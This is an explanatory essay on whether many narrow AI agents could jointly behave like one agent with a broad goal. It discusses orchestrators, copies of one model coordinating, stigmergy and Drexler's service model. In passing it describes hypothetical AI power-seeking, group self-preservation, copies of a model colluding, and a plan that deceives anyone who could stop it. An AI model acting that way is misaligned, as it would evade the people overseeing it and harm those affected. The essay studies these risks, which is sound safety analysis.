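# Can many AI systems with narrow goals act together like one agent with a broad goal?

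## What would it mean for many narrow systems to act like one broad agent?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a trained AI model, that takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Businesses and researchers often run several agents together and give each one a limited job. Most arguments about the dangers of AI concern a single system with large, long-term aims. AI safety researchers have also begun to ask whether a group of agents with limited jobs could behave like that single system, even if nobody designed the group to.

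Suppose a garden furniture retailer uses three AI agents. One buys stock at the lowest cost per chair it can get. Another sets prices each week to clear the stock without selling below cost. A third buys online advertising to get the most visits for its budget. The buying agent finds that timber suppliers give their best discounts for exclusive contracts, so it signs several. Lower costs let the pricing agent undercut other shops. As their sales fall, those shops spend less on advertising, so ads beside searches for their names become cheap, and the advertising agent buys them. More visits bring more sales, larger orders and deeper discounts. After two years the other shops have closed. From outside, this looks like a plan to dominate the market, although each agent's task was only to buy, price or advertise chairs.

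Whether the retailer's agents had such a plan depends on what makes a goal broad and what it takes for a group to have a goal.

### Narrow and broad goals

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a goal "broadly-scoped" if it applies to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". "Broad goal" means the same thing here, and a narrow goal is limited in these respects. An endnote adds four kinds of unfamiliar situation in which a broader goal still applies: the agent could achieve the goal to an extreme extent, the goal conflicts sharply with another goal, the case is not a central example of the goal, or the agent has only a small chance of making a difference. The table gives a narrow and a broad version of one goal, selling more chairs, on each dimension.

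| Dimension | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Raise sales this quarter | Raise sales indefinitely |
| Scale | On the retailer's own website | In every country and every kind of shop |
| Range of tasks | By changing prices | By anything that affects sales, from product design to lobbying |
| Unprecedented situations | Only in market conditions like past ones | In any conditions, including a collapse of the currency |
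| Extreme achievement | Up to a tenth above last year | Without limit, even with nearly every customer already won |
| Strong trade-offs | Only while other aims lose little | Even at great cost to other aims |
| Non-central examples | New chairs sold to households | Also rentals, resales and whatever else might count as a sale |
| Low chance of influence | Only by steps likely to work | Also by long shots |

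A goal can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so breadth comes in degrees. It is also easy to misjudge, because an agent that runs for only an hour may have a goal that extends beyond that hour. Ngo and colleagues point out that such an agent could reason about later consequences and launch new copies of itself with the same long-term goal, much as people pass projects on to the next generation.

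The row on low chances leaves out a further difficulty, which Ngo and colleagues take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent might have the modest goal of selling a hundred chairs by Friday, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. Once it is 99% sure of success, a plan that raises the figure to 99.9% still adds 0.009 to the expected value. If the agent maximises expected value and considers no other drawbacks, it will adopt that plan however large it is. The argument needs both assumptions. If the agent gives even a little weight to effort or disruption, the extra 0.009 soon becomes too small to justify a larger plan.

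Ngo and colleagues expect broad goals to arise in a single system mostly when it generalises beyond its training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", because it has one fewer restriction. In the furniture example, by contrast, each agent keeps its restrictions, and any breadth has to come from the combination. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, suggests this could happen. If specialisation makes AI more efficient, specialised systems will need to coordinate, and group agency "may easily emerge" from that need. This is a conjecture, and it depends on specialisation being more efficient. If it is right, it would weaken proposals to keep advanced AI safe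 by building it from many limited services.

### Why breadth matters for risk

An instrumental goal, such as making money, is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they help with many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals usually proposed as convergent are surviving, acquiring resources, gaining influence over others and protecting one's existing goals.

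How much of these an agent can use depends on its final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to keep operating. Ngo and colleagues observe that this reason lasts only until the coffee arrives. They are concerned with final goals whose instrumental goals extend over much larger scales and longer times. The retailer's buying agent can use this quarter's budget, while a system that aimed to dominate the furniture trade for decades could use cash reserves, political allies and some assurance that nobody would switch it off.

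In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim but mostly support the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

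*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a qualified defence of instrumental convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and a utility function gives each final outcome a number between 0 and 1. The value of a branch is the highest expected utility the agent can get from it. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and asks what most such agents would choose. If one branch leaves open everything that another does and more, no agent does worse by taking it, whatever its goals. Often, however, each branch leaves open something that the other closes off. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. Where a goal doesn't rank the options, it can't be used to predict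 which one the agent will choose. Predictions are better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

So a broad goal makes large amounts of power useful, but that doesn't show that a system will seek power. Thorstad's bank example works because one mind holds both the wish for money and the scruple against theft. A group of narrow agents may lack that combination. None of the retailer's agents gives any weight to the livelihoods of the other shopkeepers, because these fall outside buying, pricing and advertising. Narrow tasks limit what each agent pursues, but they can also leave out the considerations that would restrain a single agent.

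### Traits that a group can have and its members lack

In 2020 Ngo had broken goal-directed agency down into six traits:

- Self-awareness: the system's picture of the world includes the system itself and the effects of what it does.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to large or distant effects.
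- Coherence: it is internally unified towards carrying out the one plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change and does not simply repeat a pattern.

Systems can have each trait to different degrees, and Ngo offered the list as a starting point, not a full account of agency. A pocket calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist but has little of the other traits.

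The traits on the list don't all have to belong to a single network. But we learn little about groups from self-awareness, planning and consequentialism, because one capable agent can already have a fair amount of each within its own small task. Coherence, scale and flexibility are the traits that a group might have even when its members lack them.

A group of agents is coherent when their separate actions fit together into one plan. Each of the retailer's agents can be perfectly consistent about its own job while the jobs work against each other, as when the advertising agent brings in visitors for a chair that the buying agent has stopped ordering. Scale depends on what the combined choices respond to. No single agent adjusts anything according to whether the other shops survive, but the combination conceivably could. The buying agent has only one kind of move, and a ban on exclusive contracts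 would take it away. A flexible group would find another way to the same result, perhaps through prices. Flexibility belongs to the group in a case Ngo mentioned, where many AIs contribute to a plan that any one of them can carry out but cannot rethink very well.

A group can have some of these traits without the others. A team of agents repairing one software fault may be highly coherent and flexible, but its aim ends the same afternoon. A crowd of unconnected programs can have enormous effects with no coherence. The following sections use coherence, scale and flexibility as separate criteria: whether a group is unified, whether its aim is broader than its members' aims, and whether it adapts when something blocks it.

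### When it makes sense to say that a group has a goal

Nobody can open up the retailer's three agents and find a goal that belongs to all of them jointly, but the philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, offered a way of talking about goals that does not require finding one. Dennett imagined trying to predict a chess computer's moves. In principle, an opponent could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or follow the program line by line (the design stance), but neither was practical even with the best chess computers of 1971. The opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which meant supposing that the machine had the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and then working out the most rational move. Adopting this stance is a practical decision, and Dennett thought it beside the point to ask whether the computer really had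 desires. The definition in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) covers any system that can be predicted in this way, "whatever its innards", and those innards could be three separate programs.

An obvious worry is that this makes goals too easy to ascribe. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considered the theory that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the supposed desire adds nothing. A goal is worth ascribing only if doing so helps us predict something we could not have predicted as easily without it. Anyone is free to try the intentional stance, but Dennett held that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

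Dennett's stockbroker example suits groups better than his lectern example. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with many different finger movements and words, and the market will react in much the same way to all of them. Someone who tracked only the movements would miss the pattern. By the same reasoning, a result that stays the same while the members' actions vary would be evidence that a group has a goal. If the retailer kept gaining on other shops by whichever means remained open, "the group is trying to dominate the market" would be a justified explanation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds a formal test for groups on this predictive idea.

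### What a group can do and what it aims at

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals, which discussions of "emergence" tend to blur. An emergent capability is something that a group can do but none of its members can do alone. An emergent goal is one that usefully describes the group but none of its members. The paper's example of both is a termite colony. One termite may be unable to build a mound, while the colony builds it proficiently. It might also be unreasonable to attribute the goal of building a mound to one termite, while attributing it to the colony predicts the colony's behavior very well. The example also shows that an emergent goal need not be broad, since a mound is a single structure in a single place.

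Hammond and colleagues illustrate emergent capability in AI with three narrow tools: one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Joined in a loop of testing and revision, these might design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one tool. The loop need not aim at danger itself, since a person could supply the aim. Their example of emergent goals is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises user engagement or filters out unwanted content, but together the bots shift users' political views. This example is weaker because a steady drift in opinion could be a mere side effect. By the predictive standard that Hammond and colleagues take from Dennett, the bots would have a political goal only if assuming one helped to predict what they did next.

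Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the subject is speculative. They cite a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central control, but as of early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They also suggest that agents that come to rely on one another could, as a group, have self-preservation as an instrumental goal, even if none of them showed it alone.

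The three retail agents have an emergent capability. Together they can drive other shops out of business, which the buying agent could not have done without the pricing and advertising agents. To test whether they also have an emergent goal, we need a situation in which dominating the market and doing the three jobs call for different actions. Suppose a new supplier offers slightly cheaper timber than the old ones but will sell to any shop. An agent trying to dominate the market might refuse the offer and keep paying extra for exclusive contracts, to keep the timber from competitors. The buying agent, whose task is to minimize the cost per chair, switches to the new supplier. New shops open, buy the same timber and match the retailer's prices. The pricing agent cannot go below cost, and the advertising agent buys less ad space beside the new shops' names because it is expensive. The retailer's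 market share shrinks, and none of the three agents tries to win it back.

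## Does a system built from limited AI services stay limited?

The retailer's agents lost the market because each kept to its own job. If narrow systems always did that, developers could combine them into very powerful AI without creating a broad goal. Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he called such a combination "comprehensive AI services".

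The case for building a system from limited AI services rests on two claims. The capability claim is that a large enough collection of services can do anything a single general agent could do, about as well. The safety claim is that the collection will not behave like one agent pursuing a broad goal. Either claim can fail without the other. A collection might be too clumsy to compete with a single agent and still be harmless, or it might be highly capable but behave like an agent with a broad goal.

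### From single services to a general system

Shah (2019), summarizing Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that produces limited results on some task, with limited resources and in limited time. One of Drexler's examples is machine translation, in which the system receives a text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. To translate superbly, the system might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and geophysics. But its developers would train it to use little computing as well as to translate well, so training would penalize any computing it spent on other matters. Drexler inferred that a system could have superhuman knowledge of the world without behaving strategically.

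Services can also be parts of other services. A self-driving car contains services for perception, planning and guidance, and some services only coordinate others. Developing a new service is also a task, and services could do each part of it, such as interpreting what the client wants, suggesting designs, testing them and monitoring the result. Suppose the furniture retailer decides to sell in Brazil and has no software for Brazilian customs rules. A service-building service trains a customs agent, or puts one together from a translator and a document reader, and moves on to the next client. Repeating this step lets the collection take on any task that comes up, which is why Drexler called it comprehensive. In Shah's reading, the collection as a whole is generally intelligent, even though no single service needs to be.

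AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services could do it. Services that improve learning algorithms would lead to better services, including better research services, and progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. Drexler argued that few people would then have reason to build a self-modifying general agent, because the services would already offer everything it could do. Agents would still exist as products for particular jobs. People would also keep making the important decisions. Traders and soldiers may have to let machines act because machines react faster, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and a person can assess an AI's advice before acting on it.

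### Why the whole might be safer than one general agent

Shah's summary addresses the worry that a system of limited AI services is just as dangerous as a single superhuman agent. A single service whose task ends on Friday gains nothing from resources that arrive on Monday, so pursuing convergent instrumental goals would help it only if the benefits arrived before the deadline. Training narrows the service further, because a habit of searching for outlandish plans rarely helps with a small task. Similarly, Shah notes, engineers optimise racing cars for speed and buses for carrying passengers, and neither becomes a generally capable vehicle. The argument assumes that the deadline limits the agent's goal as well as its running time. The hour-long agent that launches copies of itself, which Ngo and colleagues described, shows that an agent's goal can extend beyond its running time.

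For the collection as a whole, Shah's argument is mathematical. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. One consequence of the conditions is that preferences cannot run in a circle. A group of perfectly consistent agents can have circular preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. Suppose the three retail agents vote on how to spend some spare cash, and rank the options like this:

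| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Stock | Discounts | Advertising |
| Pricing | Discounts | Advertising | Stock |
| Advertising | Advertising | Stock | Discounts |

Two of the three prefer stock to discounts, two prefer discounts to advertising, and two prefer advertising to stock. Whatever the group picks, a majority would prefer another option, so no utility function can describe the group's majority preferences.

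So a system of rational agents need not itself be a rational agent, but it may still be one. Adding an orchestrator with its own ranking removes the circular preferences. A group's goal can also matter even if the group isn't perfectly consistent. People often violate the same conditions, and we still predict them well by ascribing goals to them, which is all that Dennett's standard requires. Drexler also granted that societies and organisations "may be drawn toward convergent instrumental goals", and a large system of services with its own coordinators looks much like an organisation.

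A more practical reason for optimism is that services exchange information through defined channels. People can check what a service received and which other services it called on, even if nobody understands how it works inside. A single large network has fewer points where people can make such checks. Drexler also argued that designers could prevent collusion between services.

### Can services compete with a unified agent?

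Richard Ngo was an early critic of Drexler's model, usually abbreviated CAIS. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can rival a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his essay on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. Ngo objected only to modules whose roles people must specify or at least understand, because training tends to find better arrangements when nobody constrains it. But if a module may do any useful computation, rather than a particular known task, then each lobe of the human brain counts as a "service", and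 the combination is as dangerous as any other general agent.

Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities, which would make it more efficient to merge them into one system. Shah similarly expected that once someone could build a single general agent, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Shah based this on computer vision and language processing, where networks that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems with a more structured design.

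In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the critics were neglecting a long record of evidence on this question. He thought the dispute depended on how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency people lose by splitting them up. Firms face the same choice when they decide whether to make a part or buy it. Making it in-house works better when the part needs close coordination with the firm's core decisions, or when a contract cannot easily spell out what the firm wants. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected one main monopolist to end up controlling each industry, but most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would grow that large. Hanson saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

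Splitting a task into narrower goals can delay the result. Hanson quotes an example from the blogger Peter McCluskey, in which people break "cure cancer" into narrower goals and check that each is compatible with human welfare. The cure then arrives later than it would from a single agent, perhaps by hours or by months. McCluskey was not sure that such a delay would drive people to use a general agent, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

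Both sides now look partly right. Many skills turned out to come together in one system, much as Ngo and Shah expected, and a single general-purpose base model translates, writes code and reads contracts. Jobs turned out to be easier to divide, and developers routinely run many copies of a model and give each copy a small task. *From AGI to ASI* describes specialisation in today's groups of agents as often superficial, because it comes from prompting a generalist model, and notes that their efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. This is a problem for Drexler's safety claim, because the limits on a general model instructed to translate are only as firm as those instructions, unlike the limits of a network built so that it can only translate.

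An argument about efficiency cannot show that a collection of services would acquire a broad goal. If Ngo and Shah are right about competition, people will replace the services with unified agents, and the danger will come from those agents. Hanson's reply supports the safety claim only indirectly. Keeping services small makes it less likely that any one of them could do great harm, but they could still do harm together, as small shops can when they agree to fix prices.

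### Where a broad goal could enter

The services need an overseer to combine them, and Ngo doubted that it could be as limited as they are. It would need a broad understanding of the world to assemble them for new tasks, and it would probably need to run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by building the overseer out of limited services too. The question would then again be whether such a design can compete.

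Ngo described another danger that does not depend on the overseer's ambitions. Once one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out so well that a chief executive cannot improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners may well give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In this scenario, though, people choose the broad goal and use the services only as a means to pursue it.

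In the comments under Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a case in which nobody asks for anything open-ended. Someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service's job ends when it hands over the plan, so it has no use for power. The plan might still involve deceiving anyone who could stop it, and even causing human extinction. Shah accepted this and restated the position to say that the instrumental goals would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. Shah thought people would find it easier to spot and fix them there, but admitted this was more an intuition than an argument. But Dai was imagining a hurried developer who had removed the human reader and fed the plans straight to machines.

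Dai's example shows that a system built from limited services isn't necessarily limited itself. Drexler's limits cover how long a service runs and what it uses while running, but not what happens when other services act on its output. A plan can last longer than any of the agents that work on it.

In these cases the broad aim comes from an overseer, an owner or a plan. Drexler left open whether one could arise merely from the way services interact. In his report, he called for further study of how to avoid emergent agent-like behaviour. By Ngo's account, Drexler thought safety researchers should study which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour in systems of services. Despite all the objections, Ngo judged a superintelligent collection of services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with an unlimited goal.

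### General ability in a network nobody designed

Drexler mostly pictured developers combining services on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on systems that nobody planned as a whole. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Its "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that individually lack it. The paper describes the skills of current models as patchy, since the same model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the software around a model that steers how it works. If agents can find one another and pass on tasks, the network can cover gaps in its members' abilities.

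Cost also creates demand for many specialised agents, because the most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs and businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. A network of these agents might then gain general ability gradually as it adds skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis report that may be too much for any single agent:

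1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B for data. B uses a search tool to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, takes the figures and the market news and analyses the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can do financial analysis and none of its members can, so it has an emergent capability in Hammond and colleagues' sense. But it has no emergent goal, because agent A had the task of producing the report from the beginning, and B, C and D each work on a part of it. If a company's filings are missing, A might send B to look for press releases. That would give the group some flexibility, but we could predict it from A's task alone. The group's goal is as narrow as the original request and ends when the summary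 is finished.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups may have more than new skills. Citing the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, they write that group agents may have "representational and motivational states distinct from those of their constituents", which roughly means beliefs and goals that the members lack. They base this on a comparison with human corporations, and the financial example doesn't show that the comparison holds for AI.

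The signs that Tomašev and colleagues would use to recognise a patchwork AGI also concern ability. One is that a group routinely solves problems beyond any of its members, across many fields. Another is that stable, heavily used connections form among particular agents. A group could show both signs while doing exactly what its users asked, so a monitor that looked only for them could miss a change in the group's aims. The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose, including closed-off markets for agents, are meant to cover harmful collective behaviour as well.

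### How much one agent can now do alone

One premise of the patchwork hypothesis has quickly become outdated. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that agents could not complete long tasks, because most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software work. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. The AI may finish much sooner.

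A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. It reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Twelve hours is more than a working day, so the length of a task is now a weaker reason to divide it among several agents. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI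 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

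The gap looks much larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and ordinary office work differs from test tasks in many ways. But even a far smaller gap would leave plenty of work that a single agent can't do reliably.

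Whether a patchwork could do that work depends on whether its members have different weaknesses. An agent that can't run code can pass the job to one that can. But if every agent runs on the same base model, and that model is bad at judging which experiments are worth doing, asking another agent will not help much.

Longer horizons also make Drexler's safety claim harder to defend. A service that can carry out a day-long plan can make many more choices of its own than one that translates a page, even if both have narrow goals. Ngo described this dilemma, in which stronger services need less combining but are harder to make safe individually.

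### Groups whose members are each generally capable

Tomašev and colleagues ask how agents below human level could jointly reach it. *From AGI to ASI* discusses how many agents that have each reached that level could together become superintelligent, meaning more capable than large organisations of people. One of its examples is a fully automated corporation. Human organisations usually need layers of management because people can exchange only a limited amount of information, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Growth might also lead to more growth, because agents that save resources by dividing up the work could use the savings to run more agents and divide the work further.

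The paper repeats the suggestion, based on List and Pettit's work, that such groups may have goals distinct from their members' goals. Its conjecture about group agency relies on specialised agents needing one another. Today's groups don't meet that condition well, since their members are mostly generalists with different prompts. The paper leaves open whether groups of such similar agents can become more than the sum of their parts.

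*From AGI to ASI* notes that the members of a group could be copies of a single base agent, and that such groups could coordinate closely on goals. In Ngo's account of Drexler's view, a system of services differs from a single agent partly because its members can compete with and criticise one another. Copies may do this less. Tomašev and colleagues list shared origins among the advantages of AI groups over human ones, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. That is useful as long as the copies have the goals their developers intended. But if the base model picked up a broad goal in training, every copy may have it too, and the group could pursue that goal coherently without any new goal emerging.

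## By what routes could narrow goals combine into a broad one?

Agents that only buy, price or advertise chairs will act like one agent with a broad goal only if something links their choices. At least five kinds of link could make them do so, and a real system may contain several. The links differ in where the broad goal would be located and in whether someone or something must have that goal before the agents start work.

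| Route | Where a broad aim would reside | Must a broad goal exist already? |
|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator gives out narrow tasks | In the orchestrator or its user | Yes |
| Copies of one base model choose alike | In the dispositions they share | Not to coordinate, but yes for long-term aims |
| Agents react to traces in a shared record | In the record, or with whoever designed the agents' rules | No, though a designer may supply one |
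| Prices and other signals link the agents | Nowhere in particular | No |
| Short-lived agents hand work to successors | In the base model or in the notes passed on | Usually |

### An orchestrator gives out the parts

The retailer might add a fourth agent, an orchestrator, and tell it to make the company the country's largest seller of garden furniture. The orchestrator sends the other three agents their instructions each morning. When a supplier offers cheaper timber but will sell to any shop, the orchestrator tells the buying agent to turn the offer down. The buying agent still has a narrow task, with one extra rule about one supplier, and can follow that rule without being told its purpose.

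Developers already use this arrangement. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent passes work to other agents that run in parallel. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), a single prompt sets up a group of software agents. Some look for faults, some repair them and some review the repairs. A manager agent assigns tasks and adjusts the others' models and schedules within a budget.

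An orchestrator makes a group coherent by fitting the agents' tasks together, and flexible by assigning different tasks when one fails. The group's goal is as broad as the orchestrator's own, so this route requires an orchestrator that already has a broad goal, and the narrow agents only extend what it can do.

Dividing up a goal can also change it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) compares future AI systems to companies that give each department its own subgoal. A bureaucratic department can then capture power and turn the company towards goals unlike its original ones. Suppose the retailer's orchestrator shares out the budget according to reported results. The advertising agent reports a million visits and the buying agent reports savings of a few pence per chair, so advertising gets more of the money every month. Eventually the rest of the system works mainly to attract visits,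 and the company is pursuing one agent's narrow task on a much larger scale.

### Copies of one model choose alike

If the retailer's agents all run on the same base model, they may be able to coordinate without exchanging a word, because each can predict the others by working out what it would do itself. The standard way to study this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used these payoffs:

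| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $3 each | First gets $0, second gets $5 |
| **First player defects** | First gets $5, second gets $0 | $1 each |

The first player earns more by defecting whatever the second does, getting $5 instead of $3 if the second cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the second defects. The same is true for the second player, so both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

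Hofstadter thought this reasoning missed something when both players are fully rational and know it. Both will accept the same valid arguments, so they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then $3 each or $1 each, so a rational player should cooperate. When he tried a version of the game on twenty friends, most did not see it that way. Five of the first seven replies he recounts were to defect, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. But his friends were only roughly alike, and two copies of a model with the same input fit his assumption much better.

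Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works even for perfect copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers two players who are psychological twins. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence of, so it recommends cooperating. We can predict what a group of AI copies will do if we know which kind of reasoning they use, even if we don't know which theory is right.

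Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this on nine language models. When nobody mentioned similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, as a score from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

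The six models' behaviour makes sense if each player expects the other to change its mind when it does. Suppose both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability b, defecting earns on average b × $1 + (1 − b) × $5, or 5 − 4b dollars. Continuing to cooperate earns $3, which is more whenever b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their version of the game. They also prove that exact copies that reason this way will settle on whichever shared strategy gives the group the highest total payoff.

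The models that cooperated did so mostly for their own benefit. Their written reasoning nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom mentioned the group's total. An observer could still predict how a group of exact copies would behave by assuming that the group wanted to maximise its total payoff. The group's aim would then be broader than any member's in one respect, because it would cover all the copies, even though no broad goal existed beforehand. It would not extend to anything after the game unless the base model already had a long-term goal.

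The experiment only modestly supports the idea that large groups of copies would coordinate like this. Cooperation became very hard to achieve with more than two players. The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Of five models that the researchers tested further, only two recognised that a score based on random dice rolls or coin tosses was noise. However, Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more, so this kind of coordination may become easier.

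Choosing alike is also useless when a plan needs its members to do different things. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to any one of twenty people who sends in their name, if nobody else does. If all twenty reason identically to a definite answer, either all of them send in their names or none do, and nobody wins. Their best strategy is for each to send in their name with a probability of one in twenty, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one will. This route therefore gives copies a good deal of coherence but little flexibility, unless something else tells them apart, such as a job title or a shared list of tasks.

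Agents that are not copies might reach similar agreements if they can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, and a program that defects cannot exploit either of them. But FairBot is a very short program, and proving what a large neural network will do is much harder.

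### Agents react to traces in a shared record

When termites build a mound, each one reacts to what others have already built, and its own work changes what the next termite finds. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment instead of through messages.

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, built robots that work the same way. A person specifies a structure, and software turns it into simple rules that guarantee the robots will build it. Each robot walks round the site to find the first brick, climbs on, fetches another brick and attaches it at any vacant spot where the neighbouring bricks meet certain conditions. Then it climbs off and starts again. It can detect only the bricks and robots right beside it. The researchers demonstrated the system with three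 robots, but according to Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014), the same instructions would work for five or five hundred. The robots also recovered when the structure changed unexpectedly during building, and losing one robot did not affect the others.

As with the termite colony, the goal of building a castle describes the group but no single robot. The goal belongs to the person who chose the castle, and software derived the robots' rules from it. The shared structure makes the robots' work coherent and lets them repair damage, but their flexibility goes no further. If someone fenced off the site, nothing in the rules would lead them to build the castle elsewhere.

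Language-model agents can leave much richer traces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, comments on one another's work and task queues. Agents may also start using a shared record without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), researchers gave four agents a data store that any of them could write to. Two held complementary halves of one computation, and the other two had separate tasks. Nobody told the agents that the store was shared or asked them to collaborate, yet agents coordinated through it. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the original results, rebuilt the set-up from a written protocol and observed the same effect. However, the researchers had created the joint task themselves by splitting the computation in two.

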